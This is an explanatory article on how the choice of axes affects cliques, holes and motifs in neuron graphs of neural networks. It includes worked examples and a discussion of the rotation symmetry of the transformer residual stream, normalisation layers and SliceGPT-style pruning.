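# Basis dependence of neuron-graph topology and the privileged-basis question

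## What are a neuron graph and a privileged basis?

A neuron graph represents the individual units of an artificial neural network as nodes. An edge between two units represents a connection weight, a correlation between their activity, or a measured influence of one on the other. Researchers build these graphs to find structure that no single unit shows, such as groups of units that all correlate with one another, or wiring patterns that recur more often than expected by chance. The method comes from neuroscience, where the nodes are nerve cells. In an artificial network, a unit is only one entry in a list of numbers, and those numbers depend on the choice of axes. A privileged basis is a set of axes distinguished from others by something other than convention. Whether a network has such axes, and what distinguishes them, affects how meaningful a pattern among its units can be.

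### Units, activation vectors and axes

A neural network computes its output layer by layer. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) defines the standard layer as h = φ(Wx + b), where x is the vector from the previous layer, W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned vector, and φ is an activation function applied to each entry separately. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The vector h is the layer's activation vector for a given input, and each of its entries is the activation of one hidden neuron, meaning a unit whose output comes directly from an element-wise activation function.

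Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain two kinds of unit that papers often call "neurons": hidden neurons and residual coordinates. For every token of text (a word or a piece of one), a transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the description that much later work uses. Each block computes an update from the stream x and adds the update back. An attention layer adds information from other tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then computes hidden activations h = φ(Wx + b) from the new x and adds Vh to the stream, where V is another weight matrix. The entries of h are the hidden neurons. The entries of x are the residual coordinates, and no activation function acts on them individually.

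The same vector can have different coordinates on different axes. If an arrow has coordinates (1, −1) on ordinary horizontal and vertical axes, and both axes turn counterclockwise by 45 degrees while the arrow stays where it is, its coordinates become (0, −√2). Its length is still √2, and the angle between any two arrows also stays the same. A change of axes that preserves lengths and angles is called orthogonal, or a "rotation" for short, and a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I represents it. A residual stream has far more than two axes, and there are infinitely many ways to turn them. The 200-million-parameter model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* had a residual stream with 1,280 axes.

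### From activations to a graph

To build a neuron graph from activity, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and records every unit's activation on each one. The researcher then computes the correlation between each pair of units' activations across inputs, which gives a square table of numbers between −1 and 1. Two units are joined by an edge if their correlation is above a chosen threshold.

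Suppose five units A, B, C, D and E have these correlations: A–B 0.60, B–C 0.55, C–D 0.50, A–D 0.45, C–E 0.40, D–E 0.35, A–C 0.20, B–D 0.10, A–E 0.05 and B–E 0.05. A threshold of 0.30 keeps the first six pairs as edges. The graph is a square A–B–C–D and a triangle C–D–E that share the edge C–D.

A clique is a set of nodes in which every node has an edge to every other. In the example, C, D and E form a clique, but A, B, C and D do not, because the edges A–C and B–D are missing. A motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs more often than in a randomised graph. Six edges placed at random among five nodes form 10/6, or about 1.7, triangles on average. The example has only one, so the triangle is not a motif here.

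The clique complex of a graph is the shape formed by filling in every clique, so that a clique of three nodes becomes a solid triangle, a clique of four becomes a solid tetrahedron, and so on. These pieces are called simplices, and the dimension of each is one less than its number of nodes. In the example, the triangle C–D–E is filled in, but the square is a hole because no clique covers it. The Betti numbers β₀, β₁ and β₂ count, respectively, separate components, independent unfilled loops, and enclosed cavities, such as the inside of a hollow octahedron. At a threshold of 0.30, the example has β₀ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.

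A threshold of 0.48 would have given a chain with no hole, and one of 0.15 would have added the diagonal A–C, which splits the square into two solid triangles. Giusti, Ghrist and Bassett (2016) introduce these tools to neuroscientists in *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex*. They point out that it is difficult to choose a threshold in a principled way and that any single choice discards most of the information in the correlations. They instead go through every threshold in turn and keep the whole nested sequence of graphs, called a filtration. The filtration for the five units is as follows.

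| Threshold lowered to | New edge | Components (β₀) | Unfilled loops (β₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | A–B | 4 | 0 |
| 0.55 | B–C | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | C–D | 2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | A–D | 2 | 1 |
| 0.40 | C–E | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | D–E | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | A–C | 1 | 0 |

The edge D–E also closes a loop, but the loop's three nodes form a clique, so it is filled as soon as it appears. Persistent homology records the thresholds at which each component and hole appears and vanishes. The square's hole appears at 0.45 and vanishes at 0.20. Analysts usually interpret long-lived holes as structure and short-lived ones as noise.

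The filtration removes the arbitrary threshold but doesn't change any earlier decisions. Bailey (2026), reviewing such methods in *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems*, calls persistent homology "never fully model-free" because the result depends on how the analyst chose to represent proximity or interaction. Deciding what counts as a node is the same kind of choice, and it comes before the others.

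### The method in the brain

Neuroscientists took up these tools first. Giusti, Ghrist and Bassett list among the earliest applications a study of activity in the macaque visual cortex, in which differences between holes separated spontaneous activity from responses to natural images. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link between Structure and Function* (Reimann, Nolte and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known result on cliques. It used a digital reconstruction of a small piece of rat neocortex, with about 31,000 neurons and about 8 million connections. An earlier project had assembled the reconstruction from experimental data.

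A synapse carries signals one way, so Reimann and colleagues counted directed cliques, which are sets of neurons that all connect to one another, without cycles, from one source neuron to one sink neuron. This is stricter than ignoring direction, because when four neurons have a single one-way connection between each pair, only 24 of the 64 possible arrangements have no cycles. The reconstruction still contained as many as 80 million directed cliques of four neurons, and its largest cliques had seven or eight.

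The team compared these numbers with those from three control graphs. The first was a random graph of the same size and density. The second kept the modelled cells but wired them by a random rule. The third, the most lifelike, preserved the connection probabilities between types of neuron at each distance but not the specific pairings. All three had far fewer directed cliques of three or more neurons than the reconstruction, and the gap widened with clique size. Every reconstruction for which the team reports Betti numbers also had cavities of dimension 5, with walls made of six-neuron cliques, while the first two controls had none above dimension 3 and the third had none above dimension 4.

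In simulations, pairs of neurons that shared many large cliques also fired in closer correlation. After a stimulus, the graph of active connections passed through a regular sequence in which one-dimensional holes multiplied, higher-dimensional ones followed, and the whole pattern then collapsed. Reimann and colleagues conjecture that cliques may represent features of a stimulus and that cavities may represent associations between features. Nearly all the counts come from a model rather than from tissue. They also checked living slices, using 55 recordings of up to 12 cells at a time, and found many directed cliques of up to four neurons and one of five, at higher rates than the same sampling found in the model. Complete wiring maps of real animals have since shown directed cliques too. *Fast Directed q-Analysis for Brain Graphs* (Windisch and Unger, 2025) gives a typical largest directed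 clique of 7 neurons for the worm *C. elegans* and 25 for the fruit fly.

Reimann and colleagues' structural graph is based on physical connections. Correlation graphs, like the one in the five-unit example, come from a slightly older method that Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015) presented in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*. They started with invariance, the question of which changes to the data should leave the result unchanged. Standard matrix analysis uses eigenvalues, which stay the same under a linear change of basis. Giusti and Pastalkova's team call that invariance natural in physics but wrong for neural data. A recorded signal is often an unknown, increasing but nonlinear function of the quantity of interest, and such a function can badly distort eigenvalues. So they built a measure that depends only on the rank order of the correlations.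 Squaring every correlation in the example above turns 0.60 into 0.36 and 0.20 into 0.04, but the edges still enter in the same order, so the Betti numbers at each step stay the same.

They tried the method on 88 place cells, neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. They compared the cells' correlations with randomly shuffled versions and with geometric matrices, which they generated from random points in a cube, with correlations that fall as distance grows. The curves of Betti numbers for the real cells were about ten times lower than the shuffled ones and matched the geometric ones. Eight of nine recordings of animals exploring a box showed this pattern, as did simulated cells with intact place fields. When the team scrambled each cell's preferred locations, the counts of higher-dimensional holes left the geometric range. This is good evidence that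 the method can detect the geometry of whatever the cells respond to. The match with the geometric matrices also held in all five recordings of wheel running and three of four from REM sleep, which the team took as a sign that the hippocampal circuit itself shapes the correlations.

Clique topology is therefore invariant under monotone distortion but not under a change of basis. This limitation matters little in the hippocampus, where each place cell has a membrane, fires its own spikes, and connects to other cells through synapses. One can compute a weighted mixture of 88 cells, but the mixture has no synapses. The choice of nodes in the brain is not entirely settled, though. Papo and Buldú (2025), in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, call the definition of meaningful units non-trivial even for single neurons, since separate branches of one cell's dendrites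 can act as independent non-linear subunits, and most models leave out glial cells. These disputes are about which physical parts to count. The residual stream raises a different problem, because its coordinates may be only one of infinitely many ways to write the same vector.

### Three senses of "privileged"

Researchers use the word "privileged" for at least three properties, and a set of axes can have one of them without the others.

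The architectural sense is the original one in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special, typically an activation function. For example, ReLU turns the arrow from earlier, (1, −1), into (1, 0). In the turned axes the same arrow is (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The result depends on the axes, so the axes of a hidden layer are part of the computation. Word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input, have no privileged basis in this sense. Multiplying them by any invertible matrix M and applying M⁻¹ before the weights that follow can change the coordinates but not what the model computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* puts the residual stream in the same class as word embeddings and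 reserves the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, likewise makes this kind of privilege a condition for a neuron to be meaningful.

Having a privileged basis is a weak condition, because an activation function may encourage features, the properties of the input that the network represents, to line up with the axes but does not force them to. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, works against this alignment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) therefore broadens the architectural notion to include any directions that a function in the network treats differently from others, even if they are not the standard axes, and tests separately whether trained activations are concentrated near those directions, away from them, or neither.

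That test concerns privilege in the statistical sense, meaning that a trained network's activations look different along these axes than along random directions. This is judged from data, and the result can differ from what the architecture implies. For example, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found extreme values concentrated in particular residual coordinates, although the architecture gives no reason to expect them there. The anomaly disappeared when they randomly rotated the same activations.

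In the remaining sense, axes are privileged when they agree with something outside the network, either the axes of other networks or properties that people can interpret. As an example of the latter, Elhage, Hume and colleagues give curve detectors, which are units in an image classifier that respond to curved edges. Researchers have studied agreement between networks since Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, paired individual neurons from separately trained networks. Results so far are mixed. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers with different starting weights, architectures and training data while gradually changing the basis of their activations, and concluded that their original axes match better than chance. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, looked for the best one-to-one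 pairing of neurons between two training runs of the same network. The match was far from complete and barely improved in wider networks. At all but the narrowest widths, it was worse than the match between two untrained networks.

These findings are compatible because axes from separate runs can agree better than rotated axes would and still be far from identical. Brown and colleagues also found that later layers could not learn to undo a random rotation of an earlier one, so the axes mattered within each network even though they differed between runs.

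The architecture privileges the basis used in a graph of hidden neurons, but not the one used in a graph of residual coordinates, although training may have given those coordinates some statistical privilege. The correlate-and-threshold procedure runs on either set of activations and on any rotation of them. Each rotation produces a new table of correlations, so cliques, motifs and holes found in one basis may not appear in another.

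## How does rotating the axes change cliques, holes and motifs?

The same activations of only four units can give a graph with no edges, a graph with one edge, or a square with a hole in it, depending on the axes. This follows from a short linear algebra argument, a version of which also applies to graphs of weights.

### How a covariance matrix transforms

Suppose a researcher records n units on a fixed set of inputs and subtracts each unit's mean activation. Each input then has a column vector x with n entries. The covariance matrix S is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. Its diagonal entry Sᵢᵢ is the variance of unit i, and Sᵢⱼ is the covariance of units i and j. Whether the two units share an edge depends on their correlation, rᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ / √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ).

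In rotated axes, the same vector has coordinates Qx, where each row of Q is one of the new axes. The new covariance matrix is the average of (Qx)(Qx)ᵀ = Q(xxᵀ)Qᵀ, which equals QSQᵀ because Q is the same for every input. Each entry of the new matrix is a weighted sum of all the old entries, so each new correlation can depend on every old variance and covariance.

Rotating the axes doesn't change the eigenvalues of S. An eigenvector of S is a direction v for which Sv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along v. Since (QSQᵀ)(Qv) = QSv = λQv, the rotated matrix has the same eigenvalue, and its eigenvector Qv is the same direction in the new coordinates. Distances between inputs also stay the same, because QᵀQ = I. Persistent homology that treats the inputs as points and joins nearby ones therefore gives the same result in any axes. The topology of a neuron graph can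 change, because a rotation replaces the graph's nodes.

A rotation can also produce only a limited amount of correlation. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, measured how widely the activity of neurons in the rat's taste cortex spreads over different directions, using d = (Tr S)² / Tr(S²). Here S is the covariance matrix and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For n units, d equals n when they are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and 1 when all the activity lies along a line. They split Tr(S²) into the sum of the squared variances and the sum of the squared covariances. Both traces depend only on the eigenvalues of S, which a rotation doesn't change, so a rotation can shift part of Tr(S²) from one sum to the other but can't increase the total.

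### A worked example with four units

Suppose four uncorrelated units x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ have variances 1.9, 1, 1 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.4, their graph has no edges and four components.

Rotating the first and last axes by 45 degrees, and leaving the other two alone, gives the new units y₁ = (x₁ − x₄)/√2 and y₄ = (x₁ + x₄)/√2. Each has variance (1.9 + 0.1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.9, so their correlation is also 0.9. The graph now has one edge and three components. The edge appears because both new units contain x₁, which varies a lot, and they differ only in the sign of x₄, which varies little.

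A different rotation mixes all four units. It uses the 4×4 Hadamard matrix, a table of plus and minus ones with perpendicular rows, divided by 2:

- z₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2
- z₂ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2
- z₃ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2
- z₄ = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/2

Every new variance is (1.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.1)/4 = 1, so the covariances equal the correlations. Each covariance is the sum of the old variances divided by 4, where each variance takes the product of its signs in the two rows. This gives (1.9 − 1 + 1 − 0.1)/4 = 0.45 for z₁ and z₂, and (1.9 − 1 − 1 + 0.1)/4 = 0 for z₁ and z₄. The correlation is also 0.45 for z₁–z₃, z₂–z₄ and z₃–z₄, and 0 for z₂–z₃. At a threshold of 0.4, the graph is the square z₁–z₂–z₄–z₃ with both diagonals missing, which encloses one hole.

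This hole would not count as noise in persistent homology, because it appears at a threshold of 0.45 and lasts until the threshold reaches 0, the longest that a hole appearing at 0.45 can last.

With variances of 13, 1, 1 and 1, the same Hadamard matrix gives a clique. Each new variance is 16/4 = 4, and each covariance is (13 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 3. All six correlations are 0.75, so the four units form a solid tetrahedron with no hole.

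| Variances in the original axes | Axes used | Correlations between the four units | Graph at threshold 0.4 | β₀ | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 1, 1, 0.1 | Original | Six of 0 | No edges | 4 | 0 |
| 1.9, 1, 1, 0.1 | First and last turned by 45° | One of 0.9, five of 0 | One edge | 3 | 0 |
| 1.9, 1, 1, 0.1 | Hadamard | Four of 0.45, two of 0 | Square with a hole | 1 | 1 |
| 13, 1, 1, 1 | Original | Six of 0 | No edges | 4 | 0 |
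| 13, 1, 1, 1 | Hadamard | Six of 0.75 | Filled 4-clique | 1 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, all variances are 1 and the squared correlations add up to 0.81 (0.9² in one row and 4 × 0.45² in the other). When the axes have equal variance, the eigenvalues fix this sum, and the choice of axes determines whether it comes from one pair or four.

If all n variances are equal, the mean squared correlation is (n/d − 1)/(n − 1). A random rotation of many units gives nearly equal variances when d is large. For a residual stream with 1,280 coordinates and d = 100, the typical correlation after such a rotation would be about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.4 would leave very few edges. When one direction carries most of the variance, as in the example with a variance of 13, nearly every rotated unit contains a share of it, and most pairs of units tend to be connected.

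The strongest correlation that any choice of perpendicular axes can produce is (λmax − λmin)/(λmax + λmin), where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S. This is 0.9 for the first set of variances. The maximum is zero when all eigenvalues are equal, because then S is a multiple of the identity matrix and QSQᵀ = S for every Q.

Some rotations leave the graph unchanged even when the eigenvalues differ. Rotating x₂ and x₃ within their plane has no effect, because they have equal variances and no correlations with other units. Reordering the axes only relabels the nodes, but reversing an axis can change the graph. If z₁ changes sign, its correlations with z₂ and z₃ become −0.45, so a graph that keeps only correlations above 0.4 loses two edges and the hole. A graph built from absolute correlations keeps both edges and the hole.

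### One rotation can empty the graph

The original axes in the example have no correlations because they are eigenvectors of S. Such axes always exist because a covariance matrix is symmetric, and every symmetric n×n matrix has n perpendicular eigenvectors. If these are the rows of Q, then QSQᵀ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

One rotation therefore removes every edge from any correlation graph computed on a fixed dataset, along with any cliques or holes, such as the square and triangle among five units. Correlation is undefined for directions with no variance, and analysts usually discard such units. The correlations are exactly zero only on the dataset used to compute the eigenvectors, and small correlations would remain on new inputs from the same source.

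Eigenvector axes are the principal components of data analysis, and engineers already use them in transformers. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes a pruning method that rotates the residual stream in each block to the principal components of its activations and uses them to choose what to delete.

Published graphs can combine several layers, which complicates the argument. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, ran image classifiers on their training data and made every unit after the input a node. They set the distance between two nodes to 1 − |r|, where r is their correlation, so strongly correlated units are close whether the correlation is positive or negative. They computed persistent homology from these distances and used summaries of the holes and components to predict how much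 worse each network would do on new images than on its training images.

Rotating each layer of such a network to the eigenvectors of its own covariance matrix would remove all edges within layers, but not those between layers. For two layers with cross-covariance matrix C, separate rotations Q₁ and Q₂ give Q₁CQ₂ᵀ, which has the same sum of squared entries as C, so the covariances between the layers can all be zero only if they were zero at the start. Rotating all layers together to the eigenvectors of their joint covariance matrix would remove every edge, but each new node would mix activity from different depths, and that mixture exists at no point in the network's computation.

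### A separate graph for each text

The emptying argument applies to one covariance matrix at a time. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, compute a new one for every text. They feed a model a passage of 256 to 1,024 tokens, record each coordinate of the hidden state at every token, and correlate the coordinates across the passage. This gives a graph whose "neurons" are residual coordinates. They collect about 10,000 such graphs for each model.

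Rotating the axes can remove the correlation between two units on one text while creating one on another. For example, in text A the units have variances 1.9 and 0.1 and no correlation, while in text B both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9. On the original axes, only text A's graph has no edges. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees removes the edge from text B's graph but gives text A a correlation of 0.9 in absolute value. At 22.5 degrees, both texts have a correlation of about 0.825 in absolute value, and at every angle at least one text has a correlation at least that strong.

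If both texts have the same means and a researcher pools them in equal parts, the eigenvectors of the averaged covariance matrix lie at exactly 22.5 degrees. In those axes, the correlations of the two texts have opposite signs and cancel, so the pooled graph has no edges even though each text has a strong one.

One rotation can remove every edge from the graphs of several texts only if their covariance matrices share a full set of eigenvectors. Xu, Düker and Matteson (2021) base a statistical test on an equivalent condition in *Testing Simultaneous Diagonalizability*. Two matrices M₁ and M₂ with real, distinct eigenvalues have the same eigenvectors exactly when they commute, meaning that M₁M₂ = M₂M₁. The size of the difference M₁M₂ − M₂M₁ measures how far they are from sharing axes. For texts A and B, the difference has off-diagonal entries of −1.62 and 1.62. Statisticians call the case of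 shared eigenvectors the common principal components model, and *Limit theorem associated with Wishart matrices with application to hypothesis testing* (2020) develops a test of it for high-dimensional data. In a language model, there is no general reason for the covariance matrices of a news report and a piece of computer code to share eigenvectors.

Graphs of individual texts still depend on the axes, because a rotation changes each graph and can add or remove cliques. Short texts are especially open to such changes, because a passage of t tokens varies in at most t − 1 perpendicular directions. Zheng and colleagues' largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, has 5,120 coordinates, so even their longest passages leave at least 4,097 perpendicular directions with no variance. Rotating one of these and a direction that does vary by 45 degrees in their shared plane gives two perfectly correlated units.

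### Weights and motifs

Graphs of weights also depend on the axes, but on two sets of them, one for each layer. Suppose a weight matrix W maps activity x in one layer to the input Wx of the next. If A rotates the axes of the first layer and B rotates those of the second, the weight matrix becomes BWAᵀ. Each entry of the new matrix links a rotated unit in the first layer to a rotated unit in the second.

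The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has the non-negative singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Choosing A = Vᵀ and B = Uᵀ turns the weight matrix into Σ. Each unit in either layer then links to at most one unit in the other, so the graph has no converging, diverging or crossing links, and the motifs made of them disappear.

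For example, two sending units connect to two receiving units through a weight matrix with 2 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. Each sending unit links to both receiving units, giving four links. Rotating both pairs of axes by 45 degrees leaves two links, with weights 3 and 1, because the sum of the inputs affects only the sum of the outputs, and the difference affects only the difference.

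Rotation can also turn sparse wiring into dense wiring. If four units connect one-to-one to four others with weights of 1, rotating only the receiving side by a 4×4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2 produces 16 links, each with weight 1/2 or −1/2.

Free rotation can always remove the motifs between two layers, but not always those across a deeper network, because each middle layer has only one set of axes for both its incoming and outgoing weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives the condition for networks without activation functions. Every layer's weights can be made one-to-one at once if the output singular vectors of each weight matrix are the input singular vectors of the next. Otherwise, an analyst can remove the crossing links from one stage but will find some in the next.

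The same paper describes a case where the wiring of individual hidden units carries no information about the task. In a linear network with one hidden layer, Saxe and colleagues choose starting weights W₁ = RD₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UD₂Rᵀ, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal, V and U come from the correlations between inputs and target outputs, and R is an arbitrary orthogonal matrix. Gradient descent then learns each input–output pattern separately, and it learns more strongly correlated patterns faster. R cancels in the product W₂W₁ and does not affect the speed of learning. Two networks that differ only in R therefore compute the same function at every step of training, although their unit-to-unit weights, and any motifs in them, can be quite different.

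An activation function breaks this symmetry because its result depends on the axes. The singular value decomposition still describes W correctly, but its one-to-one links no longer describe the whole layer.

### What a clique count describes

The number of cliques, holes or motifs depends on both the activations or weights and the choice of axes. The count alone doesn't show how much each contributes, so anyone who treats it as a fact about how a network works needs a reason to prefer those axes.

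The usual comparison with shuffled data does not test whether a result depends on the axes, although it was sensible for Giusti and colleagues' place cells, where the choice of units was not in doubt. In the four-unit square, shuffling the four correlations of 0.45 and the two zeros gives another square with a hole in 3 of 15 arrangements, and a triangle with one extra edge in the other 12. A researcher could conclude that the hole is somewhat unusual for those six numbers, but not that it would exist in other axes. Shuffling only moves the correlation values between pairs, whereas rotating the axes keeps the same activations but changes the correlations. To test dependence on the axes, an analyst has to use a rotated-basis control, which repeats the analysis after random rotations of the activations.

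Statistics beyond correlation can sometimes single out axes. Suppose two independent signals have equal variance, and each is zero 90% of the time and otherwise takes a large positive or negative value. Their correlation is zero in every set of axes. But when the two are plotted against each other, most points lie at the centre or along two perpendicular lines, which are the signals' own axes. Kurtosis, which measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare large values, is 10 along each of these axes and falls to 6.5 after a turn of 45 degrees. If the signals were normally distributed, kurtosis would be 3 in every direction and no axes would stand out.

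*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) builds on this difference by proving that Varimax, a rotation method psychologists have used for decades, can recover the true axes of hidden factors if the factors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, as sparse ones are. If a set of units were this heavy-tailed, there would be a statistical reason to treat them as the right nodes, but it would come from the shape of their distributions, not from their cliques.

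Some results computed from units don't depend on the choice of axes. Suppose a linear probe, a simple trained predictor, takes the matrix S of all the covariances for a text and predicts some quantity as Tr(MS), where M holds the probe's weights. After a rotation Q, the weights QMQᵀ give exactly the same prediction, because the rotations cancel inside the trace. If such a probe succeeded, that would show that the covariances contain the information, but it would not be evidence for any particular axes. Zheng and colleagues' probes use correlations, which divide each covariance by the standard deviations along the current axes, so the equality is not exact for them. It also fails once an analyst discards weak edges or counts cliques.

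Other results depend on the axes for a good reason. In *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology*, Liu, Cole and colleagues (2023) recorded only whether each hidden neuron in a ReLU network was on or off for a given input. Each neuron switches at a boundary in the space of inputs, and together the boundaries cut that space into flat-sided regions, each with its own on–off pattern. Regions that share a face differ in exactly one neuron, so Liu and colleagues measured the distance between two inputs by the number of neurons that differ. Persistent homology on these distances detected the holes in the shape from which they had sampled the inputs, even in networks trained for unrelated purposes. The original axes are preferable here because rotating a hidden layer before recording the signs would give boundaries other than those where the ReLUs switch.

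Residual coordinates have no such switch. *ARO* (2026) shows that, in a common transformer design, the network's output can stay exactly the same when every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is rotated in the same way. The stream's correlation graph, however, changes with the axes.

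## Which parts of a network can be rotated without changing its output?

Rotating a set of activations leaves a network's output unchanged if the surrounding weights can undo the rotation before any step depends on the axes. This is always possible in the residual stream of a standard transformer, but not in an MLP's hidden layer, where the activation function acts on each entry before the next matrix can undo the rotation. The vectors inside an attention head are an intermediate case.

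### The residual stream

Anthropic gave the basic argument in a 2021 paper. Layers read from and write to the residual stream only through matrices, so rotating all these matrices together doesn't change the model's behaviour. Anthropic concluded that it makes no sense to study the stream's individual coordinates as if they were neurons.

A rotation Q changes four kinds of matrix:

| Matrix | Role | Original | Rotated |
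|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Turns a token into the first stream vector | E | QE |
| Reading | Passes the stream into a block | W | WQᵀ |
| Writing | Passes a block's result back to the stream | V | QV |
| Unembedding | Turns the last stream vector into one score per vocabulary token | U | UQᵀ |

Q also multiplies any vector that the model adds directly to the stream, such as a position embedding or the bias of a writing layer. Biases inside a block stay as they are.

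For any token, the original stream starts as some vector x and the rotated one as Qx. The first block reads WQᵀQx, which equals Wx because QᵀQ = I. The block therefore computes the same h as before, whether it is an MLP or an attention layer. It writes QVh, so the new stream is Qx + QVh = Q(x + Vh), the rotated version of the original one. The same steps apply to every later block. For the final stream x, the unembedding computes UQᵀQx = Ux, so every vocabulary token gets the same score. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states this as a theorem and proves it the same way.

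In two dimensions, a reading matrix with the single row (2, 1) maps the arrow (1, −1) to 2 − 1 = 1. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the arrow is (0, −√2) and the row is (3/√2, −1/√2), and their product is still 1.

The proof requires that no element-wise function acts on the stream. ResNets, a family of image classifiers with a similar stream, don't meet this condition because, as Anthropic notes, they apply activation functions either to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it.

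A transformer's residual stream has some special directions, given by the rows of the unembedding, one for each vocabulary token. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* calls these rows a privileged set of directions in an otherwise arbitrary space, because only the part of the final vector that lies along them affects the prediction. But the models in that paper have 50,257 of these rows and only 768 residual coordinates, so the rows can't all be axes. The rows also rotate with the stream, so they give no reason to prefer one set of axes.

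### Normalisation layers

A transformer normalises the stream before each block reads it, so the proof must also cover normalisation. Without it, any invertible matrix could replace Q, with its inverse replacing Qᵀ, and Elhage and colleagues state the argument in that general form. Normalisation requires the matrix to preserve length, apart from an overall scale factor.

RMSNorm, the normalisation used in Meta's LLaMA models, divides the stream vector x by its root mean square, which is its length divided by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. A rotation preserves length, so rotating x before normalising gives the same vector as rotating it afterwards.

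RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this step depends on the axes. Suppose x = (1, 1), the gains are 2 and 1, and the reading row is (1, 1). The root mean square is 1, so applying the gains gives (2, 1), and the block reads 3. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes both x and the row to (√2, 0). If the gains are still 2 and 1, the block now reads 2 × √2 × √2 = 4 instead of 3.

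Multiplying the gains into the reading row before rotating solves this. The row becomes (2, 1), which is (3/√2, −1/√2) in the turned axes, and the block reads 3 again. *DFRot* (2024) lists the matrices in a LLaMA block that take in the gains: the query, key and value matrices of the attention layer, and the "up" and "gate" matrices of the MLP. The last set of gains goes into the unembedding, so a model that uses the same weights for its embedding and unembedding then needs a separate copy for each.

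LayerNorm, which predates RMSNorm, first subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this distinguishes the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm doesn't commute with arbitrary rotations. But because subtracting the average is a matrix multiplication, SliceGPT can move it out of LayerNorm and into the embedding and writing matrices, which keeps the stream's average at zero. It then moves the gains and offsets into the next reading matrix and its bias, leaving plain RMSNorm. The output doesn't change, and the stream can now be rotated freely. Even before this conversion, LayerNorm gives no coordinate a special role, because the all-ones direction is at the same angle to every axis.

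LayerNorm also allows a correlation graph to change without any rotation. Adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't affect what a block reads, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, and an edit to the writing matrices adds an unrelated common signal with variance 9 to all of them. Every pair then has a correlation of 9/10 = 0.9. The graph goes from no edges to a single clique, but the model's output stays the same.

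These steps rely on normalising the branch that leads into each block, as most current language models do. The original transformer normalises the stream itself, so the gains also scale the vector that continues to later layers. A rotated copy of such a model generally needs an extra matrix wherever the stream is normalised.

### Rotations of trained models

The proof holds whether or not the weights are trained, so a trained model can still be rotated, although people often think that training fixes the stream's axes and prevents this. Elhage and colleagues tested a trained model that used RMSNorm with a single shared gain, multiplying every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The original test loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotations changed it by much less than a different random seed would.

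SliceGPT uses the symmetry to make trained language models smaller. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream to the principal components of its activations and delete the coordinates that vary least. They use a separate rotation for each block because the activations at different blocks were not aligned. If one block uses Q₁ and the next uses Q₂, the path that carries the stream past the block needs an extra matrix Q₂Q₁ᵀ. Only the deletions change the output. At a slicing level of 25%, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose from 3.32 to 4.60 for LLAMA-2 70B and from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT 66B.

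The team had first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norm, and perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. The rule for choosing what to delete was also different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the axes. Computing the principal components in single instead of double precision also raised perplexity, from 5.42 to 8.75 for LLAMA-2 70B at a slicing level of 30%.

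Activations are uncorrelated along their principal components, so rotating to those axes also removes every edge from a correlation graph. SliceGPT computes the components without first subtracting each coordinate's mean, so some correlations can remain. If it subtracted the means and skipped the deletions, the rotated model would have the same output as the original, and the coordinates that each block reads would be uncorrelated, at least on the data used to find the axes. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses the same freedom to change the weights, searching for rotations that make a trained model's weight matrices easier to compress.

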